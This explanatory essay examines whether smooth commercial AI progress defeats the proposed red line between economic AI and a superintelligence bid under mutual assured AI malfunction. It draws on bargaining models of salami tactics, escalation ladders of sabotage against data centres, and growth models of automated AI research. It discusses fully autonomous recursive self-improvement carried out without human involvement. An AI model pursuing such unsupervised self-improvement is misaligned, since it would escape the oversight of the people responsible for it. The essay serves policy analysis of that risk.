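# Whether gradual AI progress erases the line between economic AI and a bid for superintelligence

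## The proposed line between economic AI and a bid for superintelligence

Superintelligence, which nobody has built, means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists think a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, and since early 2025 they have argued over how rivals would respond to an attempt to build one. The central proposal in this debate is that great powers keep competing in commercial and ordinary military AI, while each threatens to disrupt any rival that tries to build superintelligence for itself.

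That arrangement works only if governments can tell the two activities apart. Economic AI covers systems that companies and armed forces develop and deploy for commercial or ordinary military use, with no declared aim of strategic monopoly. A superintelligence bid is a project that a rival would regard as an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. These definitions overlap because the first depends on what the developer declares and the second on what a rival believes. A company could train a model purely to sell subscriptions, and a foreign government could still regard it as a bid.

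### The proposal of March 2025

The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They posted the paper online on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation towards everyone else, and competitiveness.

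The deterrence part is the regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival. It is partly a description of the present, since they argue that AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the superpowers already live under something like it. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation whereas MAIM rests on pre-emption, so a state would act against a project before it succeeded. MAIM therefore depends heavily on the line between economic AI and a bid for superintelligence. A nuclear attack is a clear trigger, as Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but pre-emption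 requires a state to judge what another's project will become.

Nonproliferation means keeping AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It affects where the line falls because, on the authors' reasoning, a capability can be very dangerous and still give no superpower a reason to sabotage another. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of an AI with expert-level virology. He expected it to alarm the superpowers because of what rogue actors might do with it, which would give them grounds to cooperate in containing it rather than set them against each other. AI that upset the nuclear balance could set them against each other, for instance by making the oceans transparent enough to reveal missile submarines, or by yielding a missile defence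 good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike.

Competitiveness is the part of the proposal that does not restrict commerce. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build AI chips and drones and to adopt AI widely in their economies and armed forces. Hendrycks assumes that AI companies will move as fast as competition pushes them and will not stop voluntarily. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he talked about steering the later stages of the rivalry toward robotics, chips and drones, and away from being first to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues express the same hope in the conclusion of the 2025 paper, where they write that competition of this kind "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience".

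A strategy that combines deterrence with economic competitiveness needs a line between economic AI and a bid for superintelligence. A government that treated every large training run abroad as a bid would threaten the commerce the strategy is meant to protect, while one that treated none of them as a bid would deter nothing. The chapter on deterrence therefore calls for states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use. They need a red line, a threshold that is meant to trigger a rival's response when crossed.

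### Where the authors put the line

One candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone that most public discussion of AI refers to, but there is no agreed definition of it. Hendrycks, in the same interview, gave one common meaning as AI that can do the intellectual tasks a typical person can do, and added that the definition keeps changing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar at the most competent humans instead. They also report that estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047; many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. If a government threatened sabotage "at AGI", the threshold might, by some accounts, already have been passed. Hendrycks and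 colleagues concede that AGI has no clear finish line, and Hendrycks and Khoja call it a vacuous threshold for a threat.

Transformative AI, another common term, is no better as a threshold. It usually refers to AI with a large economic impact, which depends on how fast businesses and governments adopt the technology. The speed of adoption may have little to do with what the best system in a laboratory can do.

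Superintelligence has a firmer meaning, though its definition also varies. Hendrycks describes it as AI that is far better than all the world's experts at practically every intellectual task, including weapons research, AI research and running a business. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument in terms of a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains. An AI could meet Delaney's definition while still being mediocre at many tasks without strategic importance, so a rival might have to act sooner than under Hendrycks's. Under either definition, a line drawn at superintelligence itself comes too late, because the rival would already face the superintelligence it feared.

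The authors therefore look one stage earlier, to the process they think would probably produce superintelligence. They call it an intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". AI systems design the next generation of AI systems, which then designs its own successor, all without human involvement. In AI-assisted research, people still direct the work and AI systems do part of it.

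The proposal singles out recursion because it could greatly increase research effort. Hendrycks's illustration begins with one AI that does AI research very well. Its developer can copy it 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times and run the copies in parallel. He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers; it would now have 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, these figures give ten million researcher-years of thought every year, compared with two hundred. Progress might not speed up in proportion, since research also requires chips and experiments, and growth economists disagree about how much extra thinking would help. But if the arithmetic is even roughly right, a state a few months ahead could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take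 months to years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

Drawing the line at recursion is attractive because people could in principle check who or what is doing the research, and a government could apply the line without first settling what intelligence is. Hendrycks has given the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which combines a scale, a degree of autonomy and a subject of work. Most economic AI meets none of these conditions. An airline's booking agent, for example, does not design new AI systems.

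The difficulty lies in the word "fully". In one laboratory, AI might write most of the code. In a second, it might also run the experiments overnight while people choose among the results. In a third, people might approve whatever the AI recommends. All three are still doing AI-assisted research under the 2025 definition, though little more than human sign-off separates the third from a recursion. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They could therefore conclude that the process had begun in a laboratory that the 2025 definition still counts as doing AI-assisted research.

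Researchers in the field also see this problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants disagreed about red lines for autonomous research, and even supporters saw difficulties in putting one into practice. One difficulty was the term "self-improvement," which could be read loosely enough to include an AI optimizing a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Another participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. For example, a rule against fleets above a certain size is easy to state, but a developer might comply with it while automating everything that mattered.

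A second complication is that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not rule out recursion for good. It ends by proposing a slow recursion, supervised jointly by several states, once the risks are better understood. Hendrycks told his interviewer that states might accept the process under conditions such as clear sharing of the benefits. Whether a project is a bid therefore depends on both full automation and whether one state pursues it alone, fast, or without the others' consent. Identical software could be part of a bid in one data centre and not in another, so no test of the model itself can settle the question.

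### Three claims inside the objection

Critics object that ordinary commercial progress could lead to superintelligence without any single act that a rival could punish. This objection combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: capabilities rise smoothly, a state can reach superintelligence without committing a punishable act, and observers fail to react to slow change. Smooth progress alone would not defeat the proposal, since police enforce speed limits even though a car's speed rises smoothly. But deterrence would fail if a state could avoid committing a punishable act, even if capabilities jumped suddenly inside the laboratory and rivals were fully alert. It would also fail if rivals did not react, however clear the line was.

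Whether AI capabilities rise without a sudden jump is a question about the technology, and three kinds of evidence bear on it. Growth models can show under what assumptions gradual automation leads to a sudden acceleration. Measurements of what AI systems can do include a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A break in the trend of time horizons would count against the critics. Company records and experiments provide evidence of how much of the research AI already does.

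Experts have not settled whether AI progress will be gradual. Rendall and colleagues leave open both a slow development to which societies adapt and an explosion. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Even that forecast is compatible with the critics' claim, because progress can be very fast without a sudden jump.

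*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a growth model built around a quantity, R_AI, that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, improvement in AI amplifies itself; below 1, the feedback speeds up progress but isn't self-sustaining. R_AI stays below 1 in the model's smooth scenario. In others it crosses 1 for a while, and the capability gained remains after the amplification has died down. The path depends on the balance between the strength of the feedback, how far the research loop has closed, and how quickly further progress gets harder, so the same starting capability can lead to very different futures. These runs are illustrative and don't show which future is likely, but they give a reason to doubt that a rival could judge the danger from a benchmark score alone.

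The line could still hold even if every AI capability improves smoothly. Its defenders draw it where people leave the research process, and an organization can make that change on a particular day while its models improve at the usual rate. Evidence about how laboratories hand over research to AI therefore matters as much to whether the line holds as measurements of performance do.

The claim that a state can advance without a punishable act describes what is usually called salami slicing, which means reaching a forbidden goal through steps each too small to justify a response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this claim directly in *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he expects the speed-up that AI gives to researchers to increase smoothly. The same result could come about unintentionally, through a hundred product releases that each have an honest commercial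 purpose. The claim can be tested against deterrence theory and the record of how states have handled small encroachments elsewhere. Studies of detection also matter, because a state has to detect an advance before it can punish it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. If he is right, even a sudden advance might go unpunished.

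The last claim concerns the boiling-frog effect, in which observers fail to react to a large change because it arrives slowly and each new state comes to seem normal. It differs from salami slicing in the observer's state of mind. A government facing salami tactics may understand what is happening but decide that no single step is worth a confrontation, while a government affected by the boiling-frog effect has stopped noticing the change. More intelligence collection would not help the second government, because it already has the reports and finds them unremarkable.

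The best evidence on how governments would respond to gradual AI progress comes from historical cases of rivals responding to gradual advances, supplemented by exercises in which officials or experts play out an AI race. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect alarm rather than complacency. Analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between powers, which is usually slow, as a cause of war. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and a nervous one may overreact. On the other side, Hendrycks's own account of how states would come to take the matter seriously relies on a jolt. In March 2025, he expected AI to become more salient that year, perhaps after a big advance in AI agents, and important decision makers to then think through the implications. The boiling-frog worry is about what governments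 do if no such jolt comes.

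## Deterrence theory: advances too small to punish

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found modern deterrence theory, illustrated salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, and then he begins to wade. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They could see him the whole time and probably guessed what he was doing, but no single step seemed bad enough to punish.

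The example leaves open how big a step can be before it provokes a response, and why parents who can see where the steps lead don't stop them at the start. The political scientist Fearon (1996) studied both questions in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using a mathematical model of two states dividing territory.

### Why a far-sighted defender gives way

In each round of the model, one state, the challenger, takes some territory. The other state, the defender, either accepts the new border or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently, and each side suffers losses. The challenger's chance of winning depends on the territory it held before its latest grab, because it has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. If the defender accepts the grab, the challenger begins the next round stronger. Both states know all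 of this.

The challenger does best by taking just enough to leave the defender indifferent between accepting and fighting. Write x₀ for the challenger's share before the grab, x₁ for its share afterwards, p(x) for its chance of winning a war when it holds x, and c for what a war costs the defender. The discount factor δ measures patience: at 0.9, a state values a gain next round at 90% of the same gain now. If the defender is neutral towards risk, the best grab satisfies this equation:

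(1 − p(x₀)) / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − x₁) + δ [ (1 − p(x₁)) / (1 − δ) − c ]

The left side is the defender's value from fighting now. The right side is the value of one more round of peace with slightly less territory, followed by the option of fighting at slightly worse odds. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the size of each grab is c(1 − δ)².

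For illustration, suppose that each state starts with half the territory, δ is 0.9, holding the whole territory for one round is worth 1, and a war reduces the defender's payoff by 1. Fighting at once is then worth 4 to the defender. If the challenger takes one percentage point of the territory and the defender accepts, the defender gets 0.49 this round and keeps an option to fight later that is worth 3.51 today. The total is also 4, so the defender gives way. It faces the same choice in the next round with slightly lower payoffs, and after about fifty rounds it has no territory left.

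The defender can foresee all of this from the start. It gives way because a war would always be worse than losing one more slice, so salami slicing works even on a government that is not subject to the boiling-frog effect. Patience makes the slices thinner but doesn't stop the process. At a discount factor of 0.99, each slice is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the process takes five thousand rounds instead of fifty. Concern for the future does strengthen resistance in one respect, since the challenger in the first example could have taken ten points at once if territory had no effect on military strength.

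Fearon finds that war never happens in this model if three conditions hold:

1. Both states are neutral towards risk or averse to it.
2. The states can divide the disputed thing as finely as they like.
3. A state's chance of winning a war changes continuously with what it holds.

He concludes that under these conditions "salami tactics generally work".

Few people would dispute the assumption about risk, but the assumption about divisibility matters a great deal. With the numbers above, the defender would refuse a grab of more than ten points even if it knew that no others would follow, but would accept a grab of one point even though the challenger would go on to take everything else. Between those sizes, its answer depends on what it expects to happen next. Fearon shows that if the slices have a minimum size, however small, a sufficiently patient defender will fight rather than concede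 even one. The border then stays where it is, unless the challenger dislikes it enough to go to war.

Whether slicing ends in the defender's elimination depends on how much extra territory improves a state's chance of winning. If it adds little, concessions tend to stop at a roughly equal division. If a small gain changes the odds a lot, the state that starts out larger absorbs the smaller one. By analogy, slicing would be most dangerous in AI if a small lead gave a large military advantage, which is what the proponents of MAIM fear.

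### How large a shift has to be

Fearon's challenger gains power by taking things. Power can also shift because one economy grows faster than another, which is closer to what critics of MAIM mean by ordinary commercial progress. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition that covers both cases.

A rising state would like to promise its declining rival that it won't exploit its future strength, and the rival would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

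Powell works out when this is certain to happen. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states could each secure by force, and B the total value of everything they have to divide, now and in future. Fighting follows if

δM₁(next round) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left over after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. For two very patient states this reduces to a simpler formula, in which Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stake that fighting destroys:

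Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose that conflict destroys 20% of the stake, leaving 80%. A single shift of 40 percentage points gives 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is more than 0.20, so the declining state fights. A shift of 5 points gives 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, which is less than 0.20. Eight such shifts add up to the same 40 points, but none is large enough to make the state fight. A single shift would have to exceed 25 points to do so.

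This doesn't prove that the eight small shifts would pass peacefully. Powell's condition is sufficient for fighting but not necessary, so the states could still fight when it doesn't hold. The speed of the shifts matters a lot. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30% to 70%, the discount factor is 0.9, and one round's whole stake counts as 1. Fighting at the start is worth 5.6 to the declining state. If the 40-point increase comes in one jump, peace is worth at most slightly less than 5, so the declining state fights. If it comes over eight rounds, peace can be worth as much as 7.4, because the declining state can keep most of the stake while its rival is still weak.

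Now suppose the eight rounds pass quickly, with a discount factor of 0.99. Fighting at the start is worth 56 to the declining state, while peace is worth less than 49, even if that state keeps everything until the eighth shift arrives. The declining state should therefore fight at the outset, even though every individual shift is far below 25 points.

Small steps protect a rising state only if enough time passes between them. In Fearon's model, the challenger chooses the size of each grab so that the defender never quite wants to fight. In commercial AI, no government limits each release to what a rival will tolerate, so progress could be smooth and still be fast enough to make a far-sighted rival act early.

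Both models also concern relative power. If two states improve their AI at the same rate, neither gains on the other, however capable the systems become. Delaney applies this to superintelligence, noting that a state which reaches it a week late has not automatically lost, since the gap in capabilities matters more than the gap in time. A commenter on Wildeford's article agrees but adds that if AI development speeds up, a lead of a few months that used to mean little could become a large gap in capability, and so a large shift in power, even if the lead grew no longer.

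### If the last step is large

Fearon's third condition fails when a small gain suddenly changes a state's military prospects. His examples are rivers and mountain ranges. A state that holds even a tiny strip of land on the far side of a river can invade easily. If the challenger would rather fight than accept a border at the river, and the defender cares enough about the future, war breaks out there. The defender will not give up the strip because the challenger cannot commit to leaving its new advantage unused.

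In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war. Powell shows that this depends partly on how the model treats the losses from war. Fearon treats them as a one-time loss, which very patient states barely weigh against an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake, the result depends on which side sets the terms. When the dissatisfied challenger makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, any jump can still cause war, because the defender was already getting no more than it could have got by fighting. When the defender sets the terms, it has been keeping the surplus from peace, so it can absorb a smaller jump without fighting. The jump must then reach d/(1 − d) to cause war, which is again 25 points if war destroys 20% of the stake.

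A large last step would strengthen the case for MAIM. A rival might let a hundred advances pass and still have good reason to act against the next one, if it began an intelligence recursion and that recursion would bring a sudden change in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws its red line at the start of such a recursion. The threat of sabotage would be more credible there than at any earlier point. Whether the last step would be large is a question for growth models.

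Earlier small advances still matter. A state's chance of winning cannot fall below zero, so each loss limits how much it can lose later. If conflict destroys 20% of the stake, a defender whose chance has already dropped below 25% has too little left to lose for any further shift to meet Powell's condition. It would do better to accept whatever terms it could get. A government that waits for its rival to cross an unmistakable red line could find that enforcing it is no longer worthwhile.

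### Seven conditions, applied to AI

In his critique of MAIM, Abecassis approaches the problem from the practical side of deterrence theory. Drawing on work by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, he lists seven conditions that a deterrent should meet:

1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
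4. Its capability to respond is credible.
5. Its will to respond is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. If the line is at fully automated research, very little separates what a state may do from what its rivals fear. He contrasts autonomous software development, which is acceptable, with a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He expects no obvious break between the two, because AI will speed up AI researchers by a smoothly increasing amount. A laboratory might find that its researchers work 30% faster with one model, 40% faster with the next and twice as fast a year later, while each model is also a better product.

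Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible, does not remove the difficulty. A company that trains a model to be the best available programmer will probably also make it better at AI research, even unintentionally. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they can make a finished model more capable with further training and better tools. A foreign government would have to set a limit on capabilities that developers cannot reliably predict, and monitor that limit from a distance.

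In Fearon's model, the defender sees every grab as it happens and knows exactly what it means, so it has no trouble with monitoring or communication. The fifth condition still fails because the defender's threat to go to war over one small slice isn't credible. War would hurt the defender more than losing the slice would. Better intelligence about foreign laboratories would help a government meet the second condition but give it no more reason to act on what it learned.

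In Delaney's version of the argument, the United States slowly enlarges its computing capacity and its training runs, so that China never sees a clear jump that would prompt it to intervene. Nobody would want to risk a war over a training run 10% bigger than the last one, but about 25 such increases would make the runs ten times as large.

Computing power, however, is probably harder to increase in small steps than research speed. A developer can improve an algorithm by half a percent in an afternoon, but a large data centre is a single big step that takes a long time to build. Fearon's result on indivisible goods suggests that a patient rival could credibly oppose a step of that size even if it had to tolerate smaller ones. The salami argument therefore applies more strongly to Abecassis's smooth speed-up than to Delaney's growing data centres, unless developers can spread the computing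 over many smaller sites.

Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. They also give reasons to think that a response would harm the state that made it. Governments regard training AI models as normal and legitimate but a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. It would also risk retaliation. In Powell's terms these are extra costs of fighting, and the higher those costs are, the larger the shift in power a rival would tolerate.

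### Whether an ambiguous threat can work

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. They define deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, and they count strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as tools for this, alongside red lines fixed in advance. Ambiguity helps against salami tactics because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is can't safely go right up to it and must worry about every step.

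Suppose a developer expects each of eight steps to carry a 10% risk of serious sabotage. Its chance of being attacked at least once is then 57%, which might well discourage a government planning all eight steps as a bid for superintelligence. A company that decides on one release at a time faces only a 10% risk at each decision, and it may think the next product is worth that. Ambiguity is therefore likely to work better against a deliberate bid than against unplanned commercial drift, and the critics' objection is mostly about drift. Deterrence also depends on the developer believing that the 10% risk is real. If responding would harm the rival more than the step itself does, the developer has reason to doubt the threat, however vague the line is.

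Hendrycks and Khoja support their case with two analogies, one of which comes from cyber deterrence. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

This shows that a threat can work without a precise threshold of severity. But a cyberattack on the grid is an event, and the government can wait until the harm has happened, investigate who did it, and decide whether the damage was bad enough to respond. Under MAIM, a state would have to act on a trend before the harm happened, and nothing would force it to decide on any particular day. Delaney offers a similar example, in which Russia cannot know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country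 shot it down. The ambiguity is again about how bad an event has to be, and the aircraft either crosses the border or stays out. Cyber conflict below the level of catastrophe fits the critics' account better because, as Delaney also notes, states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal.

The cyber analogy has another problem. Wildeford cites much the same American doctrine, as set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack. If the ambiguous threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks on the grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, and MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage.

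The other analogy is with law, where deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that tax law, which lacks such standards, is particularly fragile. This analogy fits a gradual process better, because courts often judge a whole course of conduct. A factory whose noise increases each year can become a legal nuisance even if nobody can name the day it became one. A rival government could likewise judge three years of AI progress as a whole and find it unacceptable.

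However, a legal standard depends on a court. The parties must accept its ruling, and everyone else can learn roughly what "reasonable" means from its past decisions. Under MAIM, the state that judges an AI project is a competitor with an interest in the outcome. There are no precedents yet, and the accused state has no duty to accept the verdict. So the analogy addresses the objection that a gradual process has no punishable moment, but it doesn't explain why anyone would expect punishment.

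### Early responses and talks

Hendrycks and Khoja add that if words are not enough, a state can begin with minor sabotage to show its rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney sketches a possible escalation ladder, from cyberattacks on training runs through covert damage to data centres up to missile strikes and even nuclear detonations. He expects China would start near the bottom, which would leave time for negotiation.

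This is the strongest reply, because small responses suit small advances. In Powell's formula, a shift of just over one percentage point would justify a response that destroyed only 1% of the stake. The ladder can also create events in a process that has none. A developer that suffers a warning attack has to slow down, open itself to inspection, or move its computers somewhere safer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if it hardens its project and ignores requests for talks, its rivals will have ample confirmation of hostile intent. They add that hardening uses money meant for research, so the threat slows the project even if it doesn't stop it.

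Two things weaken the case for small responses. First, Powell's calculation assumes that fighting settles the matter and lets the winner lock in its share. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do this to an AI project, since developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version. If an attack only delays them, the attacker must keep repeating it. Second, Powell describes how this sort of burden can lead to war without any shift in power. A state may attack because it expects a decisive fight to be less of a burden than holding its rival off forever, a possibility that worried President Eisenhower in 1953.

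The target of sabotage may also not learn what it was meant to punish. The owners of a data centre cannot tell from an unexplained failure which of their activities a rival objected to, or even that a rival objected at all. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That is plausible for the risk itself, but a saboteur who wants to show which activities are off limits has to give up some secrecy and accept the resulting risk of retaliation.

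Talks could do some of this more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to start with ambiguous red lines, then use detailed discussions to keep clarifying how they would respond to specific developments. This would help with conflicts that arise from misunderstanding. For example, if China would tolerate a laboratory where AI systems write most of the code but not one without human researchers, both sides would benefit from knowing that beforehand.

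However, Powell argues that wars sometimes start because a government has come to understand its opponent better. Britain repeatedly made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. A frank conversation about AI could also lead to conflict if one side learned that the other intended to automate its research and would not share the result.

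Talking also cannot make a rising state's promises binding. But diplomats could bargain over the shift in power itself, for example by agreeing to limit computing capacity or how much research AI systems may do without people. A state that accepts such a limit gives up part of its future advantage now, which a rival can rely on more than a promise about later behavior. The limit has to apply to something both governments can measure, or advances too small to punish will resume despite the agreement.

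## Growth models: whether smooth automation ends in a sharp acceleration

The main reason to expect a large last step before superintelligence is that human researchers may limit the pace of AI research until AI can do all of their work.

### The last tasks people do

Suppose that a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over half the work and does it 100 times as fast, so that half now takes half a day. People still need 50 days for the rest. The project takes 50.5 days in total, which makes the laboratory only about twice as fast, and a quicker AI would barely help. More generally, if AI does a share f of the work at s times human speed,

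speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. With s fixed at 100, it gives these results:

| Share of work AI does (f) | Length of a 100-day project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 |

If AI's share rises by one percentage point every month, the laboratory takes about 50 months to double its speed. After 99 months it is 50 times as fast as at the start, and its speed doubles again in the 100th month. Most of the speedup comes near the end, even though automation advances at a steady rate. This is the best theoretical reason for treating the last stage as distinct.

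Eth and Davidson (2025) make a similar argument in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research nonprofit Forethought. Once AI can do 95% of the tasks in AI research, people can all move to the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as much effort. They also expect that by the time AI matches experts at the hardest tasks, it will be much better than experts at many others. That would make the final acceleration sharper. If s were 1,000, automating the last 1% of the work would make the laboratory eleven times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

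The formula gives weaker support to a red line at full automation, because although most of the acceleration comes near that point, much of it comes before. A laboratory that has automated 99% of its work already has half the final speed-up in the table. If it kept a few people on the last 1%, it would be working at 50 times its old pace and still be doing AI-assisted research under the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

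Whether the ending is sharp also depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. Suppose the share of work left to people only halves each year because the remaining tasks, such as judging which ideas deserve a large experiment, are the hardest. With s at 100, the laboratory would be about 2, 4, 7, 14 and 24 times as fast after successive years. Its speed would roughly double each year at first and then level off, with no single year standing out. Under this formula, steady automation can therefore end in a sharp acceleration but doesn't have to.

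### Progress that feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a one-off gain. A laboratory that became 100 times as fast would stay at that speed unless something pushed it further. The theory of an intelligence explosion adds a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI. Growth economists often write it like this:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of software, A is its level (how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do), R is the research input and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up software growth. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

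While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software makes growth 23% faster. If β is 1 instead, each doubling makes growth 13% slower, and growth gradually falls toward zero.

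Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over one month, and so on. Mathematically, efficiency then reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether that difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

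Eth and Davidson define the ratio, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Their best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which compared efficiency gains in image recognition with the number of researchers publishing in the field. Epoch's median estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for improvements that these studies miss, such as techniques that make a model more useful after its main training. Their best guess is that r is roughly 1 to 4, and they stress how uncertain this is.

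The low end of that guess is the point at which acceleration begins, and the upward adjustments rest on judgement rather than measurement. The estimates also come from a period when researchers' computing power was growing every year. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, r would be lower in a laboratory whose chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and add that r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. The evidence makes a self-feeding acceleration plausible but is far from establishing that one would happen.

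Even if software progress slows instead of accelerating, it might alarm a rival. If software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would become about 30 times better in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable with the current yearly rate of progress, including hardware. But these gains would start from AI that could already do all the work of an AI researcher.

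### Whether the loop is strong enough today

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show why in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Even if machines can do all the research, progress accelerates only if each improvement helps enough to produce the next one. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a laboratory could replace every researcher and still see its progress slow down.

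The nine economists behind the paper test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration needs a product greater than 1:

1. How fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort. This is the ratio λ/β again. They set it at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.
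2. How much better software raises capabilities. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Their estimate of 6.5 means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. How much each extra point raises research effort. Nobody has measured this properly, so they work out how large it would have to be.

The condition holds if each additional point makes research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

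To estimate how close laboratories are to a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, engineers whom Anthropic surveyed estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Sustaining an acceleration would require 15% per point, which would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

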